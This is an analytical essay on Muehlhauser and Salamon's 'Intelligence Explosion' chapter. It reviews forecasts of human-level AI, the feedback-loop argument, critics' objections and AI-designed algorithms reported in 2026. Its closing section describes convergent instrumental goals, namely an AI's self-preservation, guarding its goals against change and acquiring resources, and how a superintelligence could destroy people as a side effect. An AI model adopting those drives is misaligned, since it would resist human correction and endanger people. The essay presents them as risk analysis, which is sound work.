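# Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and the Singularity Hypotheses volume

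## The book, the chapter and the terms they use

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is a 26-page chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at a research institute in Berkeley, California, concerned with the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. It appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays that carries the copyright year 2012 and that Springer brought out in April 2013. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines able to design better machines produce successors that far surpass humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, review the evidence for and against three claims about it:

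1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them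 how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge includes that proviso when he quotes the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Muehlhauser and Salamon, ends the quotation just before it. Muehlhauser and Salamon's third claim is largely about what happens if the proviso fails.

### From abstract to printed chapter

In 2012 Muehlhauser was Executive Director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Salamon also worked. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* lists technological forecasting, intelligence explosion theory and the cognitive science of rationality among the subjects of his articles. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) announced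 the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January. The book's overview places both authors at the Singularity Institute, while the first page of their chapter has the new name above an email address at singularity.org.

The chapter took more than two years to reach print. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Søraker and Moor's call for essays, asked for short abstracts by 15 January 2011 and full essays of around 7,000 words by the end of September. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded with an abstract that already had the chapter's title. They thought a fairly rapid takeoff, a quick passage from human-level to far superhuman AI, would occur in all but a comparatively small range of scenarios. Muehlhauser and Salamon later claimed only "a good chance" of one.

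The chapter was still unfinished six weeks after the deadline for full essays. In *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2011) attributed the delay to the Summit, a new job as Executive Director, and the breadth of the subject. The short overview had to draw on neuroscience, hardware trends, decision theory, economics and much else, and a single paragraph could take several days because it had to summarize a whole field in a few lines with two to eight citations. Muehlhauser therefore decided to post the text in pieces and ask the forum for corrections, following the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public. One reader's rewording of a passage on uncertainty went into the printed chapter almost unchanged.

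This history helps explain why many steps in the chapter's argument are only a sentence long and rely on the works cited there. A commenter on the November post pointed out that a citation helps only if the cited work itself contains the evidence, rather than citing another paper for it.

### What the editors asked for

The four editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* were Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. In the book's opening overview, Eden, Moor and colleagues hold that scientists should not take up any version of the singularity until someone has restated it as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They put fifteen questions to the contributors, including what exactly believers claim and whether anything could refute it. They also ask which measures, if any, show that progress is accelerating, and what conditions are necessary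 and sufficient for a runaway effect.

The three claims meet that demand to different degrees. The claim about 2100 has a date, so it can be proved wrong. The claim that there is "a good chance" of an explosion, given human-level AI, includes no probability. No single outcome would refute it, though decades of human-level AI without an explosion would count heavily against it. Another comment on lukeprog's post was that the institute's concepts were too vague for new evidence to change anyone's mind. That criticism is unfair when applied to the claim about 2100, but less so when applied to the claim about an explosion.

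The book has twenty chapters in four parts. In Part I, which opens with Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, the contributors hold that superintelligence (machine intelligence that greatly surpasses that of humans) is probable. Part II deals with the values such machines might have. Part III covers the prospect that enhanced or copied human minds become superintelligent instead. Part IV contains the sceptics' essays. Short replies follow seventeen of the nineteen chapters after the overview, and they include criticism of both proponents and sceptics. The economist Robin Hanson criticises Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Yudkowsky criticises a sceptical chapter by Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. The editors printed no rejoinders to these replies.

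### Two arguments under one name

"Singularity" covers two lines of reasoning that are easy to confuse. Eden and colleagues call one of them the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technological progress has long been speeding up, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies. Its conclusion is that this transformation is likely. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* is the best-known defence of the idea, puts the date at around 2045. The evidence is a set of rising curves, mainly the amount of computation that a dollar buys. People have drawn such curves for more than a century. The American writer Henry Adams proposed in 1904 to measure progress by the coal a society burns, and in a later essay he used similar formulae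 to date the transformation to about 2025.

Good's argument relies on a threshold and a feedback loop. Once an AI is better at designing AI than the programmers who built it, whatever it does to improve itself also improves, as Salamon and Bostrom put it, "the thing that does the improving". Progress up to that point could be fast, slow or jerky, so the argument doesn't depend on a curve. The loop does require each gain in design ability to lead to further gains of a decent size, and a chart of past computer prices can't show whether that would happen. Each argument can fail without the other, because computing could keep getting cheaper for decades without any machine becoming good at AI research, or prices could level off just after one became good at it.

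Muehlhauser and Salamon build on Good's loop, and they begin by listing what they do not assume. They do not assume that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will continue, or that technological trends are exponential. They also do not assume that hardware determines the pace of software or that faster computers mean faster thought, and they allow that AI progress may slow down. Nor do they assume that intelligent machines will be conscious, or that a conventional computer architecture can support human-level intelligence. Many classic objections to AI, including John Searle's and Roger Penrose's, therefore do not affect their argument about the explosion. They give the example of a chess program, which pursues its goal very well although no one supposes it is conscious.

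Muehlhauser and Salamon also decline to tell detailed stories about the future, because each added step makes a story less likely. A story of ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of coming true. They look instead for what they call convergent outcomes, which several different paths can bring about and which gather momentum once they begin. With five independent paths, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Their examples of convergent outcomes are the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, and they cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the finding that people underestimate the likelihood of such outcomes.

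How much the appeal to many paths helps depends on how independent the paths are. If every path to human-level AI needs the same missing insight, five paths make success little more likely than one. Eyes and markets have also arisen many times, so there are cases to count, but nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. The appeal seems strongest for the claim about human-level AI, because the candidate methods differ. It gives less support to the claim about an intelligence explosion, because every path leaves the same uncertainty about how far machines can go on improving machines.

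### Why the S-curve objection mostly misses

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis contributed the chapter "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", with Kurzweil as its target. Modis argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, on which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

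Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and Modis takes this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. From this, and from the records of American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, Modis concludes that a trend just beginning to affect society can still grow roughly seven- to fourteenfold, which would fall far short of a singularity.

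Modis also fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to 28 milestones running from the Big Bang to the internet. On the exponential curve, new milestones would have arrived every six days by 2022, which did not happen. The S-curve puts the next one in 2033. This failure of the exponential curve counts against runaway extrapolation in general, though the curve was Modis's own fit and Kurzweil's date is still some way off.

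Kurzweil replies that S-curves describe single technologies. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and the amount of computation a dollar buys kept growing exponentially for over a century. He says that car accidents and AIDS deaths, which Modis also charts, have no bearing on his thesis because they are not information technologies. Modis had partly anticipated this reply, arguing that successive small S-curves form a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil dismisses this point as irrelevant, but he accepts that physics limits computing and estimates that it can still improve by a factor of trillions before reaching that limit. Both therefore accept that there is a limit, but they disagree by many orders of magnitude about where it lies.

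Vinge's reply is much shorter and more useful here. He defines the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so the relevant questions are how much computation and software that requires and whether progress will reach that level. An S-curve that flattens out above the required level is no obstacle. The same reasoning applies to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who cite Modis in their list of disclaimers and allow that trends may be S-shaped. Modis's fits don't show where the required level lies.

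The objection still has some force, because an early plateau in hardware could delay human-level AI, perhaps past 2100. Self-improvement might also follow an S-curve, with a ceiling not far above the human level. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel examine possible limits of that kind elsewhere in the book. Modis also argues that machines would have to master the workings of living bodies to overtake people, and that the robots capable of the necessary research would already need the knowledge they were looking for. But Good's loop depends on skill at designing machines, which doesn't seem to require a full understanding of human biology.

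### Intelligence, human-level AI and two ways to build it

Everything so far has used the word "intelligence" without fixing its meaning. Muehlhauser and Salamon start from a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions across the cognitive sciences converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call this ability optimization power. Following Yudkowsky, they then divide it by cost:

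intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Suppose two programs can design equally good bridges, drugs and trading strategies, but one needs an hour on a laptop for each task and the other needs a month in a data centre. They have the same optimization power, but by the paper's definition the laptop program is far more intelligent. The definition's main advantage is that it doesn't refer to human minds or IQ scores, so it can be applied to machines that may be very unlike people.

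A reader of the draft pointed out an awkward consequence of this definition. Giving a program more computers can raise its optimization power without making it more intelligent in this sense, and if the returns diminish, its measured intelligence falls. A system with vast resources and mediocre efficiency could still reshape the world, so optimization power is the relevant measure for the dangers in the third claim. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe the definition as a starting point that could be improved.

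Muehlhauser and Salamon define human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. They take the wording from Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* had "cognitive performance" where the printed chapter has "intelligence", a change that links this definition to the chapter's definition of intelligence. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does not qualify because it could not do original science. A system's weakest domains determine whether it meets the standard, so the first system to meet it will probably be well above human level in many other domains.

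Muehlhauser and Salamon distinguish two ways of building such a system. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail to reproduce human thinking. The engineers would not have to understand how general intelligence works, because evolution has already produced the software. De novo AI is AI whose software people create from scratch. The term covers a huge range of possible designs, from hand-written symbolic programs to evolutionary methods and neural networks. Today's language models count as de novo AI because nobody copied them from a brain. In the draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon borrowed a comparison to show how little these designs need to have in common, saying that to speak of "non-human intelligence" is like speaking of "non-platypus animals".

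## The first claim: human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin their case for the first claim by warning against gut feelings. Apart from weather forecasters and successful professional gamblers, they write, nearly everyone estimates probabilities badly and with too much confidence. AI researchers have made this mistake too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But people can't avoid forecasting, because a funder who decides against AI safety research is acting as though human-level AI were a long way off.

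### Six ways to estimate the date

Muehlhauser and Salamon review six methods for predicting when human-level AI will arrive and find a fault in each. The most obvious method is to ask experts. In 2012, few if any experts expected human-level AI within five years, while many expected it by 2050 or 2100. But experts often predict little better than laypeople, formal methods of pooling their opinions have a poor record on long-range forecasts, and nobody had yet shown that prediction markets can forecast technology.

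Vinge based a 1993 forecast on hardware trends, but added in a 2003 reprint that people might have powerful enough hardware and still lack the software. If the software comes late, there may be a "computing overhang", a stock of cheap computing power large enough to run thousands of AIs at once. Hardware trends are a better guide to whole brain emulation, because the software it would copy already exists in the brain. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought the remaining work was mostly engineering. It required somewhat sharper microscopes, automated scanning and image processing, and a research effort to learn what neurons and synapses do. They therefore thought emulation was the more predictable route. So far de novo AI has advanced faster, and all the leading systems of 2026 use that approach.

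Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, which might set an upper limit on the difficulty of building human-level AI. But this inference is subject to an observation selection effect. People can ask the question only where intelligence has evolved, so they would observe this success even if it had been a freak accident.

Another method is to track how many human abilities software can match, but nobody knows how to divide up those abilities or how much each one matters. Progress may also be uneven. Someone watching an infant might predict that the child will learn calculus around the year 3000, only for the child to learn it in a spurt at 17. It may help to measure progress per unit of research effort instead of per year. A man who digs 100 metres of a 10-kilometre ditch in a day should finish in 100 days, but 20 more diggers with backhoes would finish it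 much sooner. The forecaster then has to predict how much effort will go into the research.

### The coin-toss model

The remaining method uses the time since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began in earnest. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon give a simple model in which the arrival of human-level AI depends on a yearly toss of a coin with unknown weighting. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 56 years without human-level AI is (1 − p)^56.

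| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10^−56 |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

The long wait is therefore strong evidence against a high chance of AI in any given year, but it hardly distinguishes between a chance that implies an average wait of 200 years and one that implies two million.

The footnote mentions Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to get a forecast from such a record, but does not do the calculation. The rule initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next m tosses also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 56 failures by 2012 and 88 years left until the end of 2100, the chance of human-level AI by then is 1 − 57/145, or about 61%.

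That figure depends heavily on when the count begins. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention two other starting points, Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Counting from 1950 gives 58%. Counting from 2008 leaves only four failures, which raises the figure to 1 − 5/93, or about 95%. The starting assumption about p also matters. Laplace's rule gives almost no weight to tiny yearly chances, which are the ones that 56 failures cannot rule out. Jeffreys's prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, lowers the 61% to about 38%.

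The model also ignores everything except whether AI has arrived. By the end of 2026 there will be 70 failures on record, and Laplace's rule will give 51%, a lower estimate than in 2012 regardless of any progress since then. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend the model only for setting a prior, an initial estimate to revise as other evidence comes in.

### Speed bumps and accelerators

Their other evidence concerns what might slow or hasten progress. They list four speed bumps. Moore's law may end. The easy discoveries may run out, as they have in some other sciences. A war, a natural disaster or a political or economic crisis may cause a collapse that stops science. And people may not want to create their successors, or a government may prevent it. The chapter calls this last obstacle disinclination, and Chalmers and Hutter both thought it the most likely of the four.

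The list of accelerators is longer. More hardware lets existing brute-force methods run faster, makes experiments cheaper and helps researchers process enormous datasets. Large collections of human transcripts and translations had already led to the biggest advances in speech recognition and machine translation. Psychology and neuroscience had contributed reinforcement learning and neural networks. Muehlhauser and Salamon also expected more scientists with better tools, growing demand for cheap machine workers, and a race among companies and states to be first.

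Muehlhauser and Salamon's best figure measures progress in algorithms. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior played at that level with 0.015 trillion, so chess software had become 100 times more efficient in six years. Kurzweil's reply to Modis gives a larger example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Both examples show why progress need not stop when Moore's law ends, but they involve narrow, well-defined problems and don't show that anyone was close to general intelligence.

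The chapter's discussion of these accelerators has held up well. Today's language models came from combining several of them: neural networks, reinforcement learning, vast amounts of text and far more computing power.

### AIXI and the Gödel machine

Muehlhauser and Salamon put more weight on two pieces of theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. The full calculation is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goals.

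They counted these as breakthroughs because each turned a vague question into an exact one. A researcher who asks how a general intelligence should act, or when a machine should change itself, now has a formula to approximate. Schmidhuber went further, claiming that the blueprint for a universal AI already existed. There was also some experimental support, as one workable approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and *Pac-Man* from scratch. Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and thought a variant of this program might do it.

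In 2015 DeepMind published a single learning method that mastered dozens of Atari games, but it used a neural network and did not approximate AIXI. Language models are also neural networks, trained to predict text. Like AIXI, they reflect the idea that good prediction is a basis for intelligent action, but they do not weigh all computable explanations, and developers test improvements by experiment instead of waiting for a proof. So later progress drew little on either design. Muehlhauser and Salamon partly anticipated this, since they warn in another footnote that building AI is probably not just a matter of finding workable approximations to AIXI.

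Muehlhauser and Salamon base their verdict on these breakthroughs, the accelerators and the apparent feasibility of brain emulation. They conclude that it would be misguided to be 90% confident that human-level AI will arrive this century, and also wrong to be 90% confident that it won't. They call the resulting "significant probability" a reasonable claim but not a scientific one. Taken literally, the claim covers any probability between 10% and 90%. When Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, one reader wanted a probability distribution instead, and another, new to the subject, could not see how the conclusion followed from the evidence. Both had a point, because the paper lists speed bumps and accelerators without weighting them. The lists justify a wide range but don't show where in it the probability lies.

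### The slowdown hypothesis

The second speed bump, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, has a chapter of its own in Part IV. Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, accept that intelligent machines are possible, but argue that research on the mind keeps uncovering new work. A process that looked simple turns out to be two, or the study of one ability reveals another that nobody had noticed. They express this as a gap D between a machine's performance and the reference standard, where zero means that the machine has caught up. With tᵢ for the year in which research on process i begins, their equation 17.5 amounts to:

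D(t) = Σ i^(−β) · e^(−(t − tᵢ)/α)

The exponential term is the gap remaining in each process, and α sets how many years research takes to close it. The term i^(−β) gives less weight to processes discovered later. The number of processes in the sum is about (2φ)^(t/T), where T is the time a process takes to produce a new one and φ is the fraction that do so. This fraction falls over time towards a fixed level. In a simpler version, where every process counts equally and φ stays constant, the gap grows without limit. In equation 17.5, the gap stays near 1 for a century because new gaps open about as fast as research closes the old ones.

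The result depends largely on the choice of β. Plebe and Perconti plot two examples, with β at 0.9 and 0.8, but if β is above 1, late discoveries matter so little that the gap shrinks towards zero. Plebe and Perconti do not estimate β from data, and they say the equations are only meant to show how a slowdown could happen.

Plebe and Perconti's evidence has to come from history, and their main case is vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to what an animal sees, and artificial vision seemed within reach. V1 later turned out to do only a small and relatively simple part of the work. Plebe and Perconti draw a tree of 13 research fields that branched off as the subject grew, including motion, colour constancy, attention and face recognition. They find a similar pattern in language, where they thought no model had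 matched the promise of Jeffrey Elman's small neural network of 1990.

But their tree includes only simulations that follow the brain's own processes, so they don't count Deep Blue or Watson as progress. Their count measures how well scientists understand the brain, and de novo AI can succeed without that understanding. The equation also treats every process as a separate project, though Plebe and Perconti concede that one discovery can help many fields at once, and name neural networks as the outstanding example. Progress since then has come mainly from neural networks. The same general methods now work for language, images and computer code, and language models have gone far beyond Elman's toy vocabulary.

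Yudkowsky replies with an argument from evolution. Natural selection took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, he argues, the later step should have taken far longer. Instead, roughly constant selection pressure produced growing results, and a fourfold increase in brain size had large effects. Yudkowsky adds that once machines design machines, each gain feeds the next, as in a nuclear pile where every neutron yields 1.0006 new ones on average. At that rate, the reaction doubles about every 1,150 generations unless something absorbs the neutrons.

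The evolutionary record counts against a general law of diminishing returns. Plebe and Perconti's worry, however, is about human scientists discovering that their task is bigger than they thought. The record has less bearing on that, because natural selection can improve a brain without anyone understanding it. The nuclear analogy applies only after machines have become good designers, so it can't help show that they will.

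### Machines that design algorithms

Plebe and Perconti acknowledge a loophole in their argument, which is that an intelligence explosion may require only skill at designing machines and algorithms, not every human ability. They reply that "there is no example of any artificial system able to design new algorithms". This claim was a fair challenge in 2012 but is no longer true.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of such systems, credits AlphaEvolve with new, provably correct algorithms and lists data-centre scheduling and hardware design among its uses. People still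 did much of the work. They usually had to supply the problem statement, a first program and the evaluator, and the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to attribute to human steering. Every mobile phone and MRI scanner uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n samples. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results, including algorithms that compute the transform and multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than that. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected no direct practical use for any of them, but thought that the new ideas would eventually lead to some. On 24 November OpenAI followed with the minimum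 number of steps for the transform in the standard theoretical model, which is about n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the computer-checked proof. For a million samples this reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of four or five, and the model does not count data movement, so phones and scanners will keep the old method.

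The machines' multiplication algorithm builds directly on one that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, but human mathematicians build on earlier work too. The new algorithm improves on the 2021 bound, which most specialists thought was the best possible. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) calls the improvement enormous and concludes that an automated system now solves hard mathematical problems far better than any person.

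Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in neural networks, offers a way to compare how fast people and AI systems make progress. The usual measure of a method's speed is an exponent, which is 3 for the schoolbook method. People lowered the record from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371339 in 2024, according to the history in Fortnow and Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). A DeepMind system lowered it slightly further in August 2026. OpenAI's October release brought it down to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop more than twenty times as large as the one people achieved in those 34 years. Three weeks later, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explained the method for human readers.

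Plebe and Perconti found no machine with the ability they called most crucial to the singularity hypothesis. Machines now have that ability at a superhuman level in some areas, where the questions are exact and a computer can check the answers. Designing a better AI also involves choosing which experiments to run and judging unclear results, so success with the Fourier transform doesn't guarantee success there.

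### The claim in late 2026

No system yet meets the chapter's definition of human-level AI, which requires human ability in virtually all domains. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, has long argued that models lack the basic ability to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintains that this is why they cannot simply take over office work. AI also lags in physical skills. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

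Forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner than 2050 or 2100, the dates given by the chapter's experts. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that the DeepMind co-founder expects artificial general intelligence in two to three years. By this Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he proposes testing whether a system that knows only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. The news site Digg, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), reported that Legg put the chance at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg also co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the survey behind the chapter's definition of intelligence.

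Others give dates for something stronger than human-level AI. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more sceptical, mainly about the consequences. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which is compatible with human-level AI well before 2100.

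The chapter's warning about overconfident experts still applies, and some of these forecasters have a stake in the matter. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. But the first claim could be true even if all their dates are wrong. Full automation could take five times as long as Erdil expects and still arrive before 2100. The chapter's upper limit of 90% now looks too cautious. Collapse and disinclination, the two speed bumps unrelated to technical difficulty, are the most likely to prove the claim wrong. Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, but a halt would have to last more than seventy years to make the first claim false.

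## The second and third claims: from human-level AI to superintelligence, and what follows

Muehlhauser and Salamon think it unlikely that people are near the ceiling of possible intelligence. Humans are more probably just the first species to have evolved this much of it. Their argument that machines would go much further, and perhaps quickly, has three premises:

1. Software minds have advantages over brains that would let them far surpass humanity as a whole.
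2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself.
3. Once AIs design AI better than people do, each improvement helps to produce the next.

### What machines have over brains

The chapter lists seven advantages.

| Advantage | Limit on people | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 85–100 billion neurons | Fill a warehouse with hardware |
| Speed | Nerve signals travel at 75 metres per second at most | Move to faster hardware |
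| Serial depth | The brain can't quickly do a calculation of more than about 100 successive steps | Run very long chains of steps |
| Copying | Each person must learn a skill separately | Copy a trained AI, skills and memories included |
| Editing | Surgeons can't make precise, repeatable changes to a brain | Change the settings or code and test the result |
| Shared goals | Colleagues want different things | Copies can all work towards the same end |
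| Rationality | People lack consistent, stable goals | Follow the best plan, however tedious |

The evidence for the hardware advantage is thin. Muehlhauser and Salamon note that human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzees' and that brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35. That means differences in brain size account for only about 12% of the variation in IQ (0.35 squared). The correlation also comes from comparing people, whose brains share one design and differ modestly in size, so it is weak evidence about a brain ten times as large. The comparison with chimpanzees is weak too, because the wiring changed along with the size. *New report*, which announced a 2013 study by Yudkowsky, warns against reading the growth of our ancestors' brains as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size. Muehlhauser and Salamon offer the numbers only as a rough guide, and add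 that a larger machine would need different algorithms to make use of its size.

AI systems have since provided better evidence. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* reports that some of the company's researchers noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter.

Copying is the least open to doubt of the seven advantages. A person who takes a course improves only their own work, whereas an AI that becomes 10% better at earning money can be copied to replace every other AI on the available hardware. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare this to the pharmacy chain CVS, which can copy a better prescription system to more than 4,000 shops. But copies share their blind spots, so a million of them might all neglect the same promising idea.

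The claim about rationality has held up worst. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected that programmers could program machines to be far more rational than people. But nobody writes a language model's reasoning line by line, and models learn from human text, including the mistakes in it.

### The feedback loop

Better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason to improve its own reasoning. Muehlhauser and Salamon call the "self" in "self-improvement" something of a misnomer, because an AI could edit its own code while running, but it could also build a separate successor, or several AIs could design the next generation together. The argument may hold even if no AI has this motive, because companies have their own reasons to use AI for AI research.

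The loop's speed depends on the work that AI can't yet do. In a footnote that draws on Hanson, Muehlhauser and Salamon explain that these remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. Suppose an AI design project takes people 100 days. If AI does half the work instantly, 50 days remain, and automating one more percentage point saves only one day. If AI does 98% of the work instantly, two days remain, and one more point halves that time. If f is the automated share, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). The speed-up changes a great deal if the automated work takes some time, as the right-hand column shows.

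| Share automated | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.82 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| 98% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

Under the footnote's assumption, an observer would see little acceleration until automation was nearly complete, and then a great deal. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, automating the last few percent of the work matters much less.

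The chapter leaves open how fast takeoff would be and whether one superintelligence or several would emerge. It refers readers to a 2008 exchange that makes up much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The chapter also treats the loop as a single process, whereas Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three: one driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. "A good chance" of at least one of these is easier to defend than a good chance of the software-only kind, which would probably leave the least time to react.

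### McDermott's objection

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people will probably build AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, replied that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Checking a school timetable for clashes is easy, but constructing one can be very hard. If P ≠ NP, no program can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP as they get larger. McDermott's definition of an extendible method requires each new program to solve every case of such problems quickly, at a size that grows with every step.

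Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P probably differs from NP, but answer that an explosion requires only programs that vastly outperform people, who can't solve these problems quickly either. Software that finds good timetables for most schools could replace human planners without finding a perfect one for every conceivable school. Their answer seems right, because a limit that applies equally to brains and computers doesn't show that computers must stop near the level of brains.

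McDermott also pointed out that ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, answers that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, but that assumption is what is in dispute. He defends it with a "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. He has no conclusive argument for this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

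Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better at teaching than anyone alive, could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion. Something about designing AI has to keep the gains from shrinking. One candidate is that machines, unlike pupils, can be given bigger brains. Muehlhauser and Salamon leave the details of the process to Chalmers, so their second claim is no stronger than his thesis on this point.

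### Why the outcome could be ruinous

For the third claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon rely on work by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on convergent instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve almost any final goal. They list four:

1. Self-preservation, because an AI can't pursue its goals after someone destroys it.
2. Keeping its present final goals, because a future version with other goals would stop pursuing them.
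3. Improving its own rationality and intelligence.
4. Acquiring as many resources as possible.

Muehlhauser and Salamon add Bostrom's argument that intelligence can serve any goal. Making an AI more intelligent would make it better at achieving its goals but wouldn't improve the goals themselves, though they allow that this may be less true of early brain emulations. A superintelligence could therefore destroy people without hostility, as a side effect of using resources for its own goals. They quote Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." They also argue that people could not bargain with a superintelligence, just as chimpanzees cannot bargain with people.

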